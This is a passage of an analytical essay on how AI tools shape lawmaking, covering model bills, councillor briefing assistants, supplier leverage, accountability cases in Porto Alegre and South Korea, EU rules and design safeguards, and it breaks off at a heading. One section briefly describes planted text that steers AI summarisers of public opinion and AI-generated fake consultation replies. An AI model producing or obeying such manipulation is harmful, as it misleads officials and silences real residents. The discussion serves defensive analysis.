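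Congress created the CBO in 1974 because the president had far more capacity to analyse the budget than it did. Six years later the office had all the leading economic models. When Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, his allies could not simply dismiss its forecasts, so they began to commission models with conservative assumptions. A deputy assistant secretary of labour described the advantage of having a model by saying that "some numbers beat no numbers every time."

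The CBO is the best precedent for hoping that automated advice can strengthen a legislature. Congress paid for it and controlled it, and it had its own experts and the same tools as the executive. But better forecasts didn't always change votes. A Treasury model correctly predicted that Reagan's tax changes would reduce revenue, and Congress passed them anyway while both parties competed for the credit.

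The study also chose models that had been in use for more than five years, so it provides little evidence of how often governments bought models and abandoned them. Not everyone could take part in modelling. The CBO reportedly spent over $1 million on one supplier's services in 1980, and agency staff needed about two years of training to run MATH by themselves. King and Kraemer argued that someone should provide modelling support for legitimate positions that lacked it, and that a single modelling group should not serve every side.

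Language models make part of that proposal affordable. A small opposition group could now commission its own brief on the transport plan, and if that brief included road pricing when the officials' brief did not, members could ask why. But the Washington contests were useful because an opponent could run the same model, change one assumption and see the effect on the forecast. Two parties can't test their chatbots' rival recommendations for Mill Road this way if nobody recorded how each chatbot weighs bus passengers against drivers. Rival briefs are therefore better for finding missing options than for settling which option is best.

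### Ready-made bills

Outside interests were giving legislators finished bills long before chatbots could write them. Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as a subsidy helps explain why this free work is influential. Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if they aim to buy votes or change minds. Hall and Deardorff suggest that these allies mainly lack time. When a lobbyist does some of an ally's work, the ally does more of what she already wanted to do.

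Suppose a councillor has 20 hours a month for two causes she supports, buses and housing, and gives 10 hours to each. The bus company offers to match every hour she spends on buses with an hour of research and drafting. If she keeps the same split, buses now get 20 hours of work. But each hour she spends on buses now yields twice as much work, so she may move two hours from housing to buses.

| | Her hours on buses | Company's hours | Total for buses | Total for housing |
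|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the offer | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Same timetable | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Two hours moved | 12 | 12 | 24 | 8 |

Her opinions are the same in all three rows. Housing loses two hours in the last one although nobody lobbied against it.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) turned this kind of help into a large operation. Conservative activists founded it in 1973 to bring companies together with state legislators. Its task forces write model bills that members can introduce in their home legislatures. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) reports that legislators paid $50 a year to belong, while companies paid between $7,000 and $25,000. ALEC also answered research questions, often within hours, and supplied expert witnesses. Tommy Thompson, later governor of Wisconsin, recalled that he would take ideas from its meetings, "disguise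 them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'"

Hertel-Fernandez combined leaked ALEC documents from 1995 with a survey of state legislators from the same year to find out who used ALEC's bills. The bills were more likely to become law where legislators had fewer resources and spent less time on policy, and also where conservatives controlled the state. Their sponsors were more often Republican, conservative and junior. These are correlations from one year, and states with part-time legislatures may differ in other ways. They still fit Hall and Deardorff's account well, since the legislators who took the help were short of time and already sympathetic.

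Researchers and journalists have since counted copied bills. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, compared nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from one business group with state legislation from 1995 to 2013. In 2019, USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a count covering model bills from many interest groups. ALEC had also published its own figures for 2009.

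| Count | Period | Introduced | Enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALEC's own figures | 2009 | 826 | 115 | 14% |
| Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin | 1995–2013 | 10,370 | 1,573 | 15% |
| Newspaper investigation | Eight years | More than 10,000 | More than 2,100 | About 21% |

The counts use different definitions. The newspapers looked for bills copied almost entirely, while Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin also included bills that shared a proposal's underlying concepts. Their total averages about 11 bills introduced and fewer than two enacted per state per year, across 50 states and 19 years. *Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* warns against concluding from such material that special interests dominate lawmaking before comparing model bills with other sources, such as other states, which legislators also copy from.

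Like a model bill, an AI-written bill arrives fully drafted, with a justification, and requires almost no work from a busy legislator. Hertel-Fernandez's findings suggest that part-time and junior members will rely on AI-written bills most, though nobody has yet tested this.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to purpose. ALEC's corporate members wanted particular laws, and according to a New York Times report that Hertel-Fernandez quotes, they sometimes blocked drafts that most of the legislators on a task force preferred. A general chatbot will draft a bill for a trade union as readily as for a prison company. In the example above, it would match the councillor's hours on housing as well as on buses, so she would have no reason to neglect housing. A chatbot could reduce the value of a lobbyist's subsidy by making the same help available for every cause.

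Lobbyists can use chatbots too, and this removes one of the checks on them. Investigators found copied bills by matching their wording, but a lobbyist can now ask for fifty versions of one proposal, each in a different state's style and with local examples. The chatbot may also have learned from published model bills. A legislator who asks it for a self-defence law could receive provisions that an interest group designed, without the group's name on them, and not know that the group exists.

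### An analyst for each councillor

The strongest case that AI could shift influence towards members comes from New Zealand. In *Smart Support for Councillors*, Clark (2025) argues that part-time councillors depend too much on full-time staff, who decide when councillors receive information, which options a report evaluates and how it frames the question. A big-city councillor might have to read 500 to 1,000 pages per round of meetings, often in two or three days. Giving each councillor a researcher would solve the problem, but most councils couldn't afford it, so Clark proposes AI as a cheaper substitute.

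The publisher is the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank supported by chief executives of major New Zealand businesses. It has argued elsewhere that council chief executives have too much power and that mayors should have more. Clark also links councillors' lack of analytical tools to unsustainable increases in spending. These views affect what the tool is supposed to look for, though they don't make the argument wrong.

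Clark illustrates the proposal with a 68-page paper on Wellington's transport plan, which the city council considered in December 2024. In the example, a councillor uploads the paper and gets a summary within minutes. She then asks about risks and flaws, and the assistant lists missing cost estimates, uncertain funding, a lack of binding milestones and little attention to accessibility. It also suggests questions for the meeting and describes how an economist might see the plan.

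Clark calls this a "fictitious scenario". It is part of a think tank's proposal, and no councillor used the output in a real meeting. The example can't show whether an experienced councillor would have found the same problems in an hour, or whether officials could have answered half of the questions by pointing to another document. Strategy papers also often lack costs and milestones, so a model might list these gaps after reading very little.

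Still, the example partly answers the worry that officials control the set of options. The assistant worked from the officials' own paper and pointed out omissions in it. When a councillor asks in public where the costs are, officials find it harder to pass over them. The councillor also chooses the point of view from which the assistant replies. The reply from an economist's point of view focused on market failure and funding, while a request for a disability campaigner's view would probably have produced more on accessibility.

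It is difficult to decide who should run the assistant under this proposal. Clark would prefer councils to provide a secure tool, because councillors who use personal accounts may upload confidential reports. But council staff would normally buy the tool, load documents into it and write its standing instructions. Clark warns that a tool biased towards the council's material would defeat its purpose. A rule like the Italian parliament's, which limits AI to internal sources, could create this bias in a council even if everyone followed it honestly, because the bus company's critics rarely write internal documents.

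Staff have had a head start in New Zealand too, which fits the pattern Kraemer and Kling described. The New Zealand Initiative's newsletter on *Smart Support for Councillors* (2025) mentions a digital assistant for residents, software that processed public submissions, and a council whose staff reported saving 38 minutes a day, but says tools for elected members are "so far missing".

### The firms that supply the models

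Governments also depended on outside suppliers for policy models. Data Resources, Incorporated (DRI) sold its economic model as a package with data, forecasts and consultants, and King and Kraemer report that every federal body that did economic analysis adopted it. The firm marketed the package hard, and specialists moved between suppliers and agencies, but Kraemer and King concluded that sales efforts mattered less than demand, because agencies kept only the models that helped them plan or win arguments.

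Today's suppliers have influence that DRI lacked, because their products write advice as well as calculate numbers. A supplier's default settings might favour short answers, three options or a cautious tone. The company may choose these defaults to suit customers who write emails rather than policy advice. But if most offices leave the defaults alone, as people often do with software, one product team's decision about length can remove a fourth option from hundreds of briefs. Where one product dominates, as ChatGPT does in the US House's spending records, other products will do little to restore that option.

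Suppliers also replace their models. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that outages, sudden model changes or a supplier's bargaining power could all alter decisions if AI became central to the democratic process. For example, a committee might ask a system to compare three options in March and again in June. If the supplier has changed the model in between, the system may now rank option C above option B even though the evidence is the same. Members could easily assume that something that happened in the spring caused the change.

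Bargaining power comes from the cost of leaving. Suppose a parliament pays £200,000 a year for its assistant, and a rival offers an equally good one at the same price. Moving the documents, rewriting the instructions and retraining staff would cost £300,000 once. Over a three-year contract, the current supplier can add up to

£300,000 ÷ 3 = £100,000 a year

before the parliament would save money by leaving. The supplier could use the same leverage to resist an audit or to insist on terms that the parliament dislikes.

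A parliament can reduce this dependence by using several suppliers, as the European Parliament plans to do on its own platform, or by running a downloaded model, which a company can't alter remotely. But a downloaded model needs staff who can maintain it, and small legislatures and most councils don't have them.

The conflict of interest is clearest when legislators regulate AI itself. If a member asks a chatbot whether AI companies should be liable for the harm their products cause, the company that trained the chatbot has a financial stake in her vote. Evidence that a supplier has deliberately slanted such answers is hard to find, and a supplier caught doing so would lose customers. Members have long accepted briefings from regulated industries, but those briefings name the industry they come from.

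### People who write the inputs

People without access to the software can still influence its output by writing the material it reads. Suppose 1,000 residents reply to the consultation on Mill Road, with 600 supporting the bus lane and 400 opposing it. One opponent then uses AI to produce 500 more objections under invented names, each worded differently. With 900 replies now against the plan and 600 in favour, a brief could accurately report that 60% of replies opposed it. Better sorting software would not help, because it would correctly classify the invented replies as objections.

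Stokel-Walker raises the possibility that foreign states could skew a government's decisions in this way. Officials can give more weight to good reasons than to the number of responses, because a consultation isn't a referendum. But AI can also invent varied reasons, so a tool that lists each distinct argument once is only partly protected.

Filtering out suspicious replies gives influence to whoever designs the filter. When fifty real residents with a real complaint about access to the pharmacy all sign a charity's standard letter, their replies look more suspicious than 500 invented ones in varied prose. If the software merges the fifty replies into one, the residents lose influence and may never learn why. Stokel-Walker notes that the filtering method becomes part of the decision-making system once officials use it for consequential decisions.

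People can also write text to steer the software that summarises it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes how planted text can attack AI systems that write statements of a group's shared opinion, by amplifying some views, suppressing others or redirecting the apparent consensus. Unlike an ordinary lobbyist, the attacker doesn't need to persuade anyone, and a councillor who reads the summary sees only what the public appears to think.

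### Who commissions the tool

Vigano and Gambacciani summarise three possible futures for parliaments that the IPU has described. In an "AI-augmented assembly", AI supports members' judgement and they remain in charge. In a "data-driven legislature", analysis of evidence increasingly displaces political debate. In a "shadow legislature", the executive holds the AI.

The same software could contribute to any of these futures. Suppose a system reads the transport plan and writes four pages on it. A group of councillors commissioning it might tell it to look for missing costs and include objections from outside the council, while the chief executive might tell it to explain the officials' recommendation clearly. Both versions would save councillors the same amount of reading time, but only the first would help them challenge the officials. If a council told the system to rank the options by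 a formula and always adopted the top one, it would be moving towards the data-driven future, and influence would pass to whoever wrote the formula.

Vigano and Gambacciani judge that Italy is currently closest to the augmented assembly, and that it is not a shadow legislature because its parliament has developed more AI tools than most. The rules do leave decisions with members, but the number of tools is a poor measure of a parliament's position relative to the government. Ten programs that sort amendments and transcribe speeches would not help a committee question the finance ministry's forecast, whereas one independent budget model might, as the CBO showed.

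The three futures also describe parliament as a single body, although its members compete with one another. Albania's governing party has been promised AI assistants. If they work, Albania's parliament will have more AI than most parliaments, but the opposition will be worse off than before.

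## Who answers for a decision the system shaped?

Influence over a law is less worrying when the people who have it must answer for how they use it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body or public that the actor answers to. The actor has to explain and justify their actions, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A minister answers to parliament in this way, and members of parliament answer to voters at elections.

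Bovens requires all three parts. A council that publishes every document it holds is transparent, but it is accountable only if a particular body examines the documents and can question the council about them. The consequences can be as mild as having to explain a mistake on television. They need not happen, but they have to be possible, or the actor is only volunteering information.

### An open vote on a list of unknown origin

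Suppose a councillor votes openly for option B in a transport plan. Her brief listed three options, and nobody on the committee knows how the system arrived at them. Afterwards a resident asks her why the council never considered road pricing.

| | Her vote for option B | The list of three options |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | She can say why she preferred B to A and C | She doesn't know why road pricing is missing |
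| Questions | Residents, colleagues and reporters can question her | Nobody knows whom to ask |
| Consequences | She can lose her seat | Whoever shaped the list faces none |

The councillor cannot explain an omission she knew nothing about, so questioning her about it fails too. Yet she is the only one who could face consequences, since she could lose votes over it.

A committee can examine the cost of any option on the list without knowing who thought of it, so the origin of a good option doesn't matter once it is listed. How the list was drawn up still matters, because the committee can't examine options that were left out.

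The omission is hard to trace to one person, a difficulty Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The supplier set a default of three options, a council officer chose which documents to load, a colleague wrote the standing instructions, and the councillor asked about bus lanes. None of them decided to exclude road pricing. Bovens describes several ways for a forum to deal with this. It can hold the whole organisation to account, without having to work out who did what. It can blame the person at the top, as is usual in politics. It can also judge each person by their own contribution, which is fairest but requires a record of those contributions.

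In November 2026, Roberta Metsola, the European Parliament's president, told members that they remain responsible for every decision, Stanciuc reports. This gives voters someone to punish but no explanation, because a member can accept the blame for a missing option without knowing why it was missing.

### The water-meter law

Ramiro Rosário, the councillor in Porto Alegre, could have explained the aim of his ordinance but perhaps not its details, because he had neither written nor changed any of the text. His prompt, which Scottish Legal News' *Brazil* reproduces, specified little more than that aim and that the law should originate in the legislature, not the executive. ChatGPT produced the text in about 15 seconds. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the text included the chatbot's own suggestions. If a colleague had asked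 why a particular clause was there, Rosário might have had to think of a reason on the spot.

Rosário's colleagues didn't know to ask where the proposal came from. The council passed the ordinance unanimously, and the mayor signed it. Rosário later told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Daily Journal, that if he had revealed the source beforehand, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote".

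That remark can serve as a defence of secrecy. His colleagues judged the text without prejudice against its author, as examiners do when they mark anonymous scripts. But councillors also have to decide how closely to read a proposal, and they had good reason to read this one more closely than a text by the council's lawyers. According to To Vima's *The city that's trying to replace politicians with computers*, the law was also "purposefully boring", and Rosário calculated that it would pass easily. The unanimous vote is therefore poor evidence of how councillors would treat an AI-written law on a subject they disagreed about.

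The council's president criticised Rosário, reporters interviewed him, and voters could take the episode into account at the next election. This scrutiny came after the law had taken effect, and only because he chose to reveal the source.

### "I asked Gemini"

On 20 October 2026 the head of South Korea's new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency attended a cabinet meeting chaired by President Lee Jae Myung. The heads of investigative bodies had customarily stayed away, and the opposition objected that this agency might one day have to investigate the president or his ministers. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) describes how Lee published answers from Google's chatbot the next day, naming his source in the heading "I asked Gemini". According to the answers, the objection contradicted the law that places the agency under the president's authority.

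Segye Ilbo's *국정현안 'AI답변' 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적* (2026), a Korean newspaper report, describes criticism that the president had relied on a private company's AI instead of an official legal review. Parliament could have summoned the person who wrote an official review.

Opposition politicians then asked Gemini their own questions. Kim Jae-won asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the agency's neutrality, and the chatbot answered that it could. Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that Gemini had described regular attendance as inappropriate. Na Kyung-won accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question".

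The answers may not conflict. Lee's answer concerned what the law allows, while Kim's concerned how attendance would look, and a president can damage trust by doing something legal. Each side quoted a chatbot on the question that suited it, so their disagreement about priorities looked like one about facts.

Accountability worked better in this episode than in Porto Alegre. Opponents questioned Lee within a day, and he replied with his own reasons, whereas his first post had offered only a citation. He argued that supervising state affairs was his constitutional duty and that keeping agency heads out of public meetings would not make them neutral. His senior secretary for public relations, Sung Ki-hong, said the president had only checked facts about the law and had not asked AI how to govern. Because Lee named Gemini, his opponents could also test it with other questions, which they couldn't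 have done with an aide's unpublished memo.

### Asking for the prompts

Most politicians don't publish their conversations with chatbots, so outsiders have tried to obtain them under freedom-of-information laws. New Scientist obtained seven prompts this way from Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. They included a request for podcasts he should appear on and a question about what "digital inclusion" means. AlgorithmWatch reports that the British government later rejected requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious".

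In Germany, AlgorithmWatch asked for chatbot prompts that the chancellor and two ministers had written in their official capacities. The digital ministry denied that Karsten Wildberger had used chatbots as minister, although he had told Die Zeit that he used them for an hour or two a day. Both statements can be true if the ministry considers it private when he uses chatbots to structure his thoughts. AlgorithmWatch doubts that this falls outside his job, because those thoughts affect what the ministry does.

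The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär, and the chancellery missed its deadline. Yet Chancellor Friedrich Merz had said in a speech that he tried an AI tool on a pension bill and found its suggestions astonishing, "even down to specific wording". Merz and Wildberger volunteered more in public than AlgorithmWatch could obtain by using the law. A duty to disclose official use achieves little if the office that holds the records can define "official" so narrowly.

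Legislators' records are even harder to obtain, because freedom of information laws mostly cover governments. The US Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress. The British act covers the two Houses of Parliament and local councils as institutions, but not individual MPs. It covers a councillor's papers only if she holds them on the council's behalf, so it probably wouldn't cover a chat that helped her decide her own vote. The European Parliament gives the public access to documents that members formally table. A citizen can therefore read an amendment but has no right to see the chatbot conversation that produced it.

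There are good reasons for some of this protection. Constituents write to members in confidence, and members need to explore bad ideas without having them reported in the press. If the councillor had to publish every prompt, she might stop asking a chatbot for the best case against her own position, which is one of the more useful things it can give her.

### Labels

The European Parliament's AI labelling rule binds its staff but not its members. According to TechRadar, the rule requires an "AI-assisted" disclaimer. Metsola has said that people should know when AI was used, because voters must be able to hold lawmakers to account. But according to Stanciuc, making the planned guidelines binding on members may require changing the Parliament's rules of procedure, which its constitutional affairs committee would handle.

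The Parliament employs its staff and can give them instructions, whereas members answer to voters. This explains why the two are treated differently, but the difference is harder to defend. Voters can remove members but not officials, yet members don't have to tell voters anything.

Labels are most useful when the reader can act on them. If members had labelled the amendments that cited non-existent laws, the Parliament's lawyers would have known to check those citations first. A voter learns much less from the same label, because "AI-assisted" could mean that software corrected the grammar or that it chose the policy. AlgorithmWatch asks of labelling rules, "What should readers do with the label?" It argues that a label is not a safeguard if the only answer is to be aware.

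An Irish MEP from the Fianna Fáil party has proposed more specific rules. The Irish Times' *Fianna Fáil MEP proposes AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy* (2026) reports that they would restrict the use of AI for tasks such as deciding how to vote and drafting parliamentary speeches. Members could still use AI to summarise proposed laws and to generate ideas or policy options. AI could therefore influence what members vote on, which can matter as much as how they vote.

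On 12 November 2026 the full European Parliament backed a resolution on AI in the EU's institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) reports that members wanted political responsibility to stay with people and opposed leaving political decisions entirely to machines. A member could easily comply by skimming an AI-written amendment and signing it, since the decision would not be purely automated, though AlgorithmWatch would call it rubber-stamping.

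### Voiding the law

Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, wants to invalidate laws that AI has in effect decided. NPR reported that she planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 to prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. Legislators could still use AI for research and analysis, and the amendment would not completely ban its use in drafting. Two-thirds of each house would have to approve the proposal before it went to voters. Krell chose a constitutional amendment partly because she hopes to start a public conversation about the role of AI.

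She didn't explain how anyone would determine that AI had replaced human judgement. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says such a rule must be precise about what it prohibits and for whom. He questions how lawmakers could distinguish AI-assisted drafting from cases where a machine had effectively made the decision.

The Porto Alegre ordinance illustrates his point. Rosário chose the aim, ChatGPT wrote the text, and a 36-member council approved it. People made the decision if it lay in the aim or the vote, but if it lay in the clauses, they didn't make it, at least not before the vote. Software that detects AI-written text couldn't show whether a person made the decision, because a member might carefully consider every clause a chatbot wrote, or copy out a chatbot's idea by hand without examining it. A court would need her chats and an honest account of her thinking.

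The penalty would also fall on the wrong people. If a court struck down a tenants' rights law because its sponsor had relied too heavily on a chatbot, tenants would lose their protection and the sponsor might lose nothing. Landlords who disliked the law would have a new way to attack it, and might search for evidence of AI use just to do so. In Bovens's terms, the amendment would add a severe consequence without first requiring anyone to keep or provide the explanation.

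### The gap in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates some uses of AI as "high-risk", and one of its categories covers the administration of justice and democratic processes. The democratic part concerns systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. On a plain reading, the category doesn't cover software that writes a councillor's brief, ranks her options or drafts her amendment, because her vote on a transport plan, for example, is neither an election nor a referendum.

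The part on justice does cover systems intended to help courts research and interpret the law. A tool can therefore be high-risk when it helps a judge apply a statute but not when it helps a legislator write one. One argument for this difference is that a judge's mistake can send a particular person to prison, whereas a legislator's proposal still has to go through debate and a vote. But a mistake in a statute can affect millions of people, and debate is unlikely to catch it if everyone taking part has read the same brief.

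High-risk status would help with the first part of accountability. Suppliers must document how high-risk systems work and design them to keep logs, which could help a committee find out why an option was missing. These duties may not apply for some time, even to listed systems. During work to amend the Act, MEPs proposed 2 December 2027 as the start date for them, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

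The Act's separate transparency rules require disclosure when AI-generated text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A member who reads through an AI-written article and publishes it under her own name would normally qualify for this exception. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, said that MEPs "must lead by example" as these rules take effect, but in most cases their disclosure would be voluntary.

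### Staff and lobbyists write laws too

Staff and lobbyists, most of whom voters know little about, already draft many laws, so it may seem unfair to demand that legislators account for their use of chatbots. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested to NPR that some of the public's unease about AI-written laws is an "ick factor".

The usual reply is that people can find out who a human drafter works for and can question the drafter. If the transport plan omits road pricing, the committee can summon the official who wrote it. The official may remember the reason, has to give some answer, and could be fired for misleading councillors. A lobbyist who supplies false figures risks losing access to the member who repeated them.

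Advice that legislators get from people can be traced in principle, but often it isn't. State legislators introduced model bills for decades without naming the source, and researchers needed leaked documents to trace many of them. When a lobbyist suggests a clause by telephone, there may be no record at all. A chatbot conversation can leave a complete record of the question and answer, and a researcher can repeat the question a hundred times to see how often a policy such as road pricing appears. If legislators had to keep these records and make them available for review, AI advice could be easier to trace than much of the advice it replaces.

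Questioning the model is still a poor substitute for questioning an official. If the committee asks why the model left out road pricing, it will generate a plausible explanation that may have nothing to do with how it produced the original list. The supplier may also have replaced the model by then. Knowing the source of a text is also less useful when the source is a model. A councillor who learns that the bus company wrote an amendment knows which clauses to distrust, but learning that it came from Gemini gives her no such clue. However, Google probably has no stake in what happens to Mill Road.

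Members already rely on staff and lobbyists for drafting, so it would be unreasonable to require them to write everything themselves. But that doesn't justify keeping AI use secret. Many legislatures have introduced lobbying registers because hidden influence was already a problem, and it would be odd to use hidden lobbying as a reason to accept hidden AI use.

### What the public accepts

Most people in Britain and Japan are wary of AI in parliament, even as an adviser. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) reports online surveys from November 2024 in which respondents rated two uses of AI from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). These are the average ratings.

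| Use of AI | UK (990 people) | Japan (2,117 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Respondents in both countries preferred AI as an adviser to AI as a decider, but the gap was much larger in Britain. Almost half of British respondents gave AI as an adviser the lowest rating, and nearly four in five gave AI as a decider that rating. The adviser result is striking because the question mentioned "better decisions", which should have made the idea more attractive. The word "robots" in the decider question may have made that idea less attractive.

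General attitudes to AI explained more of the British answers than trust in government did. Each extra point of agreement that AI has many beneficial applications, on a seven-point scale, was associated with 0.23 points more support for AI as an adviser. People at opposite ends of that scale differed by about 1.4 points, other things being equal. The equivalent difference for trust in government was about 0.3 points. British graduates were more favourable than others to AI advice but less favourable to AI decisions, so they may have been distinguishing between the two, as the survey did.

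Pickering and colleagues recommend safeguards such as audit trails and appeals to build public confidence. That may be good advice, but they didn't ask survey respondents whether they would accept AI in parliament with safeguards. They also excluded people who answered "don't know" or skipped questions, which removed about a quarter of the British sample and a fifth of the Japanese one. Many more people have used AI since 2024, so public views may have changed.

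The two questions also leave out the most important case here, a system that gives a councillor three options, which supports her decision but also determines which options she sees. Someone who approves of AI advice might object to that, particularly if neither the councillor nor anyone else could explain why it selected those three.

Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) found in *Support for AI in Public Administration* that the public in both countries was relatively open to AI handling routine administrative tasks. But a UK experiment suggests that this openness is fragile. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) asked people to read descriptions of tax, welfare and bail services, some run by people and others using AI. Descriptions that stressed AI's efficiency raised trust in government but made people feel less in control. Both trust and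 the sense of control fell sharply when the descriptions emphasised that people could not understand or challenge the system's decisions, or that the government could no longer take the work back from it.

The experiment didn't involve legislators, but people's objections to a system they can't understand or challenge closely match the first two parts of Bovens's definition. A council that told residents only how many hours its new briefing tool saved might win their approval at first, but lose it when someone asked about road pricing and nobody could answer.

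## Which designs and rules keep the choice with elected members?

A council that wants someone to be able to answer the resident's question about road pricing has to plan for it when setting up its briefing tool. The main proposals are human review, repeated questions, opposing briefs, links to sources, logs, and asking members for their own view before they see a recommendation. These address different faults, and nearly all of them take some of the time that councillors hoped to save.

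### What a reviewer has to check

Most official guidance on government AI calls for a "human in the loop". The IPU's *Human autonomy and oversight* defines this as a person mediating every decision the system makes. A councillor who skims the system's brief and then votes meets that definition, even if the brief left out every option but one, because the system itself decides nothing.

AlgorithmWatch found the same gap in guidance from several governments and EU bodies. The UK's AI Playbook, for example, requires officials to "review and validate AI outputs", which assumes they can tell what the AI contributed. Officials learn that they should review a text but not how to find a slant that a fact-check would miss.

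A committee could give the reviewer a specific job instead. For the transport plan, an officer would check every figure and legal citation against the original. She would list any alternatives in the plan or the consultation replies that the brief omits, and confirm what happens if the committee rejects the plan. She would then sign the brief and note her changes. Checking 20 figures and citations at three minutes each would take an hour, and the other tasks might take two more. For a committee of fifteen, one officer's three hours would replace the 45 hours needed if every member did the work alone.

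The officer's colleagues may also have written the plan, which would give her a reason not to look hard for alternatives. A committee could reduce that problem by choosing a reviewer from outside the transport department.

### Asking more than once

A councillor can ask a system the same question several times, reword it, or try a second model. The German federal guidelines and a University of Cambridge guide advise trying several prompts for each task, and AlgorithmWatch supports this advice. This helps counter the randomness of a single answer and the influence of the councillor's own wording.

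Repetition helps most with options that the model mentions fairly often. If one answer includes an option with probability *p*, and the answers are independent, the chance that *n* answers include it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share of single answers that include the option | Chance in 5 answers | Chance in 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% |

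If a model suggests road pricing in a fifth of its answers, asking it five times will probably produce that suggestion at least once. A little-known scheme from a neighbouring town might appear in only one answer in a hundred, so it probably won't come up even in twenty attempts. Adding a second model helps only if it leaves out different options from the first.

Rewording the question from an opponent's point of view is probably a better use of time than repeating it. If the councillor favours closing Mill Road and the system's assessment of the evidence reverses when she writes as an opponent, she knows not to rely on either answer. AlgorithmWatch's small tests show that such reversals happen, but not that officials who use several prompts make better decisions.

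Each extra four-page answer takes about eight minutes to read. Shorter answers would take less time, but AlgorithmWatch cites research suggesting that asking for them can lead to more inaccuracies.

### Briefs that take sides

A committee could also receive two briefs, one making the best case for closing Mill Road and the other the best case against. This makes a slant easier to see, because each brief is likely to contain evidence that the other leaves out. The Dutch school-board experiments support this idea indirectly, since most people in them overrode a score that conflicted with a written evaluation in front of them. However, models that argue opposite sides can still drift in the same direction. Both briefs may also miss an alternative, such as road pricing when the question is about a bus lane.

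Koshy and Mordue (2025), in *Strengthening democracy*, tried a related design on three bills in Canada's parliament. For each bill, they gave the full transcript of a final debate to GPT-4o-mini, a small, now outdated OpenAI model. They asked it for the key theme and for three conservative and three liberal policies that reflected the debate. They then compared these proposals with the bill and checked that each one was based on what members had said.

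| Bill | A proposal that the bill lacked | A central part of the bill that the model missed |
|---|---|---|
| Net-zero emissions | Economic impact assessments | The advisory body |
| Forced labour in supply chains | Support for victims | The public registry of reports |
| Online news | Direct funding for local journalism | The regulator's role |

For the forced-labour bill, the model also proposed harsher penalties and direct liability for executives, which reflected complaints in the debate that the bill was too weak. A member could use such a list to see which demands were missing from the text. For online news, the model recommended both less regulation and more. Koshy and Mordue reasonably treat this as reflecting a divided debate, but a member who wanted advice would find it confusing.

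The design is less suited to finding marginal positions than Koshy and Mordue suggest. Their prompt asked for the key theme, which favours prominent arguments. A regional party's objection may also be neither liberal nor conservative. They confirmed that the proposals came from the debate, but they don't report how many arguments the model left out. No legislators tried the tool.

To find marginal positions, a committee could ask for a list of every distinct argument, with who made it and where it appears in the record. A clerk could then read a random sample of the speeches or consultation replies to check for missing arguments. A member could read forty arguments in 20 minutes, at half a minute each. The pharmacy argument would be much more likely to appear on such a list.

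### Links to sources and a record of changes

Linking each claim to the page that supports it helps counter confabulation. The link has to be quick to use, because people correct fewer AI errors when correcting them takes extra effort. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* similarly argues that people often ignore an AI's explanations because they choose strategically whether to engage with them. Each link should therefore open the exact paragraph that supports the claim. At three minutes per claim, checking ten claims would take a councillor half an hour.

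The IPU's *Federal Assembly of Switzerland embeds trust at the heart of technology* (2026) describes a pilot in which Switzerland's parliamentary library tested source links in a search system. The system shows the parliamentary documents behind every generated answer. Users can also switch off the generated text and read only the documents.

Library staff who tested prototypes preferred to see some irrelevant documents rather than miss an important one, so the developers lowered the system's confidence threshold from 0.1, the technically optimal setting, to 0.05. The lower threshold leaves more irrelevant material to read. The IPU connects this choice to minority debates and niche issues, which a stricter filter could drop. In the pilot, searching by both meaning and exact words also worked better than either method alone, which should help with problems such as confusing "art. 3" with "art.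 13".

This evidence comes from inside a parliament, but library staff did the testing. The IPU doesn't report whether members opened the sources or made different decisions. Links also lead only to material that the brief mentions, so a reader can check every link without discovering that an option is missing.

A log can help explain a missing option. It would record the model's version, its standing instructions, the documents and passages it used, the prompts, and any changes people made to the brief. When the resident asks about road pricing, a clerk could then find out whether the search missed it, the model left it out, or an officer deleted it.

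Software can save most of these records automatically, so the main work is reading them. AlgorithmWatch argues that whether documentation changes behaviour or just creates paperwork depends on whether anyone uses the records. It also wants organisations to compare AI use across users. For example, a clerk could spend an hour comparing the option lists that committee members received. To protect private conversations, the council could log only the shared briefing tool and let members volunteer anything else.

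### Deciding before reading the advice

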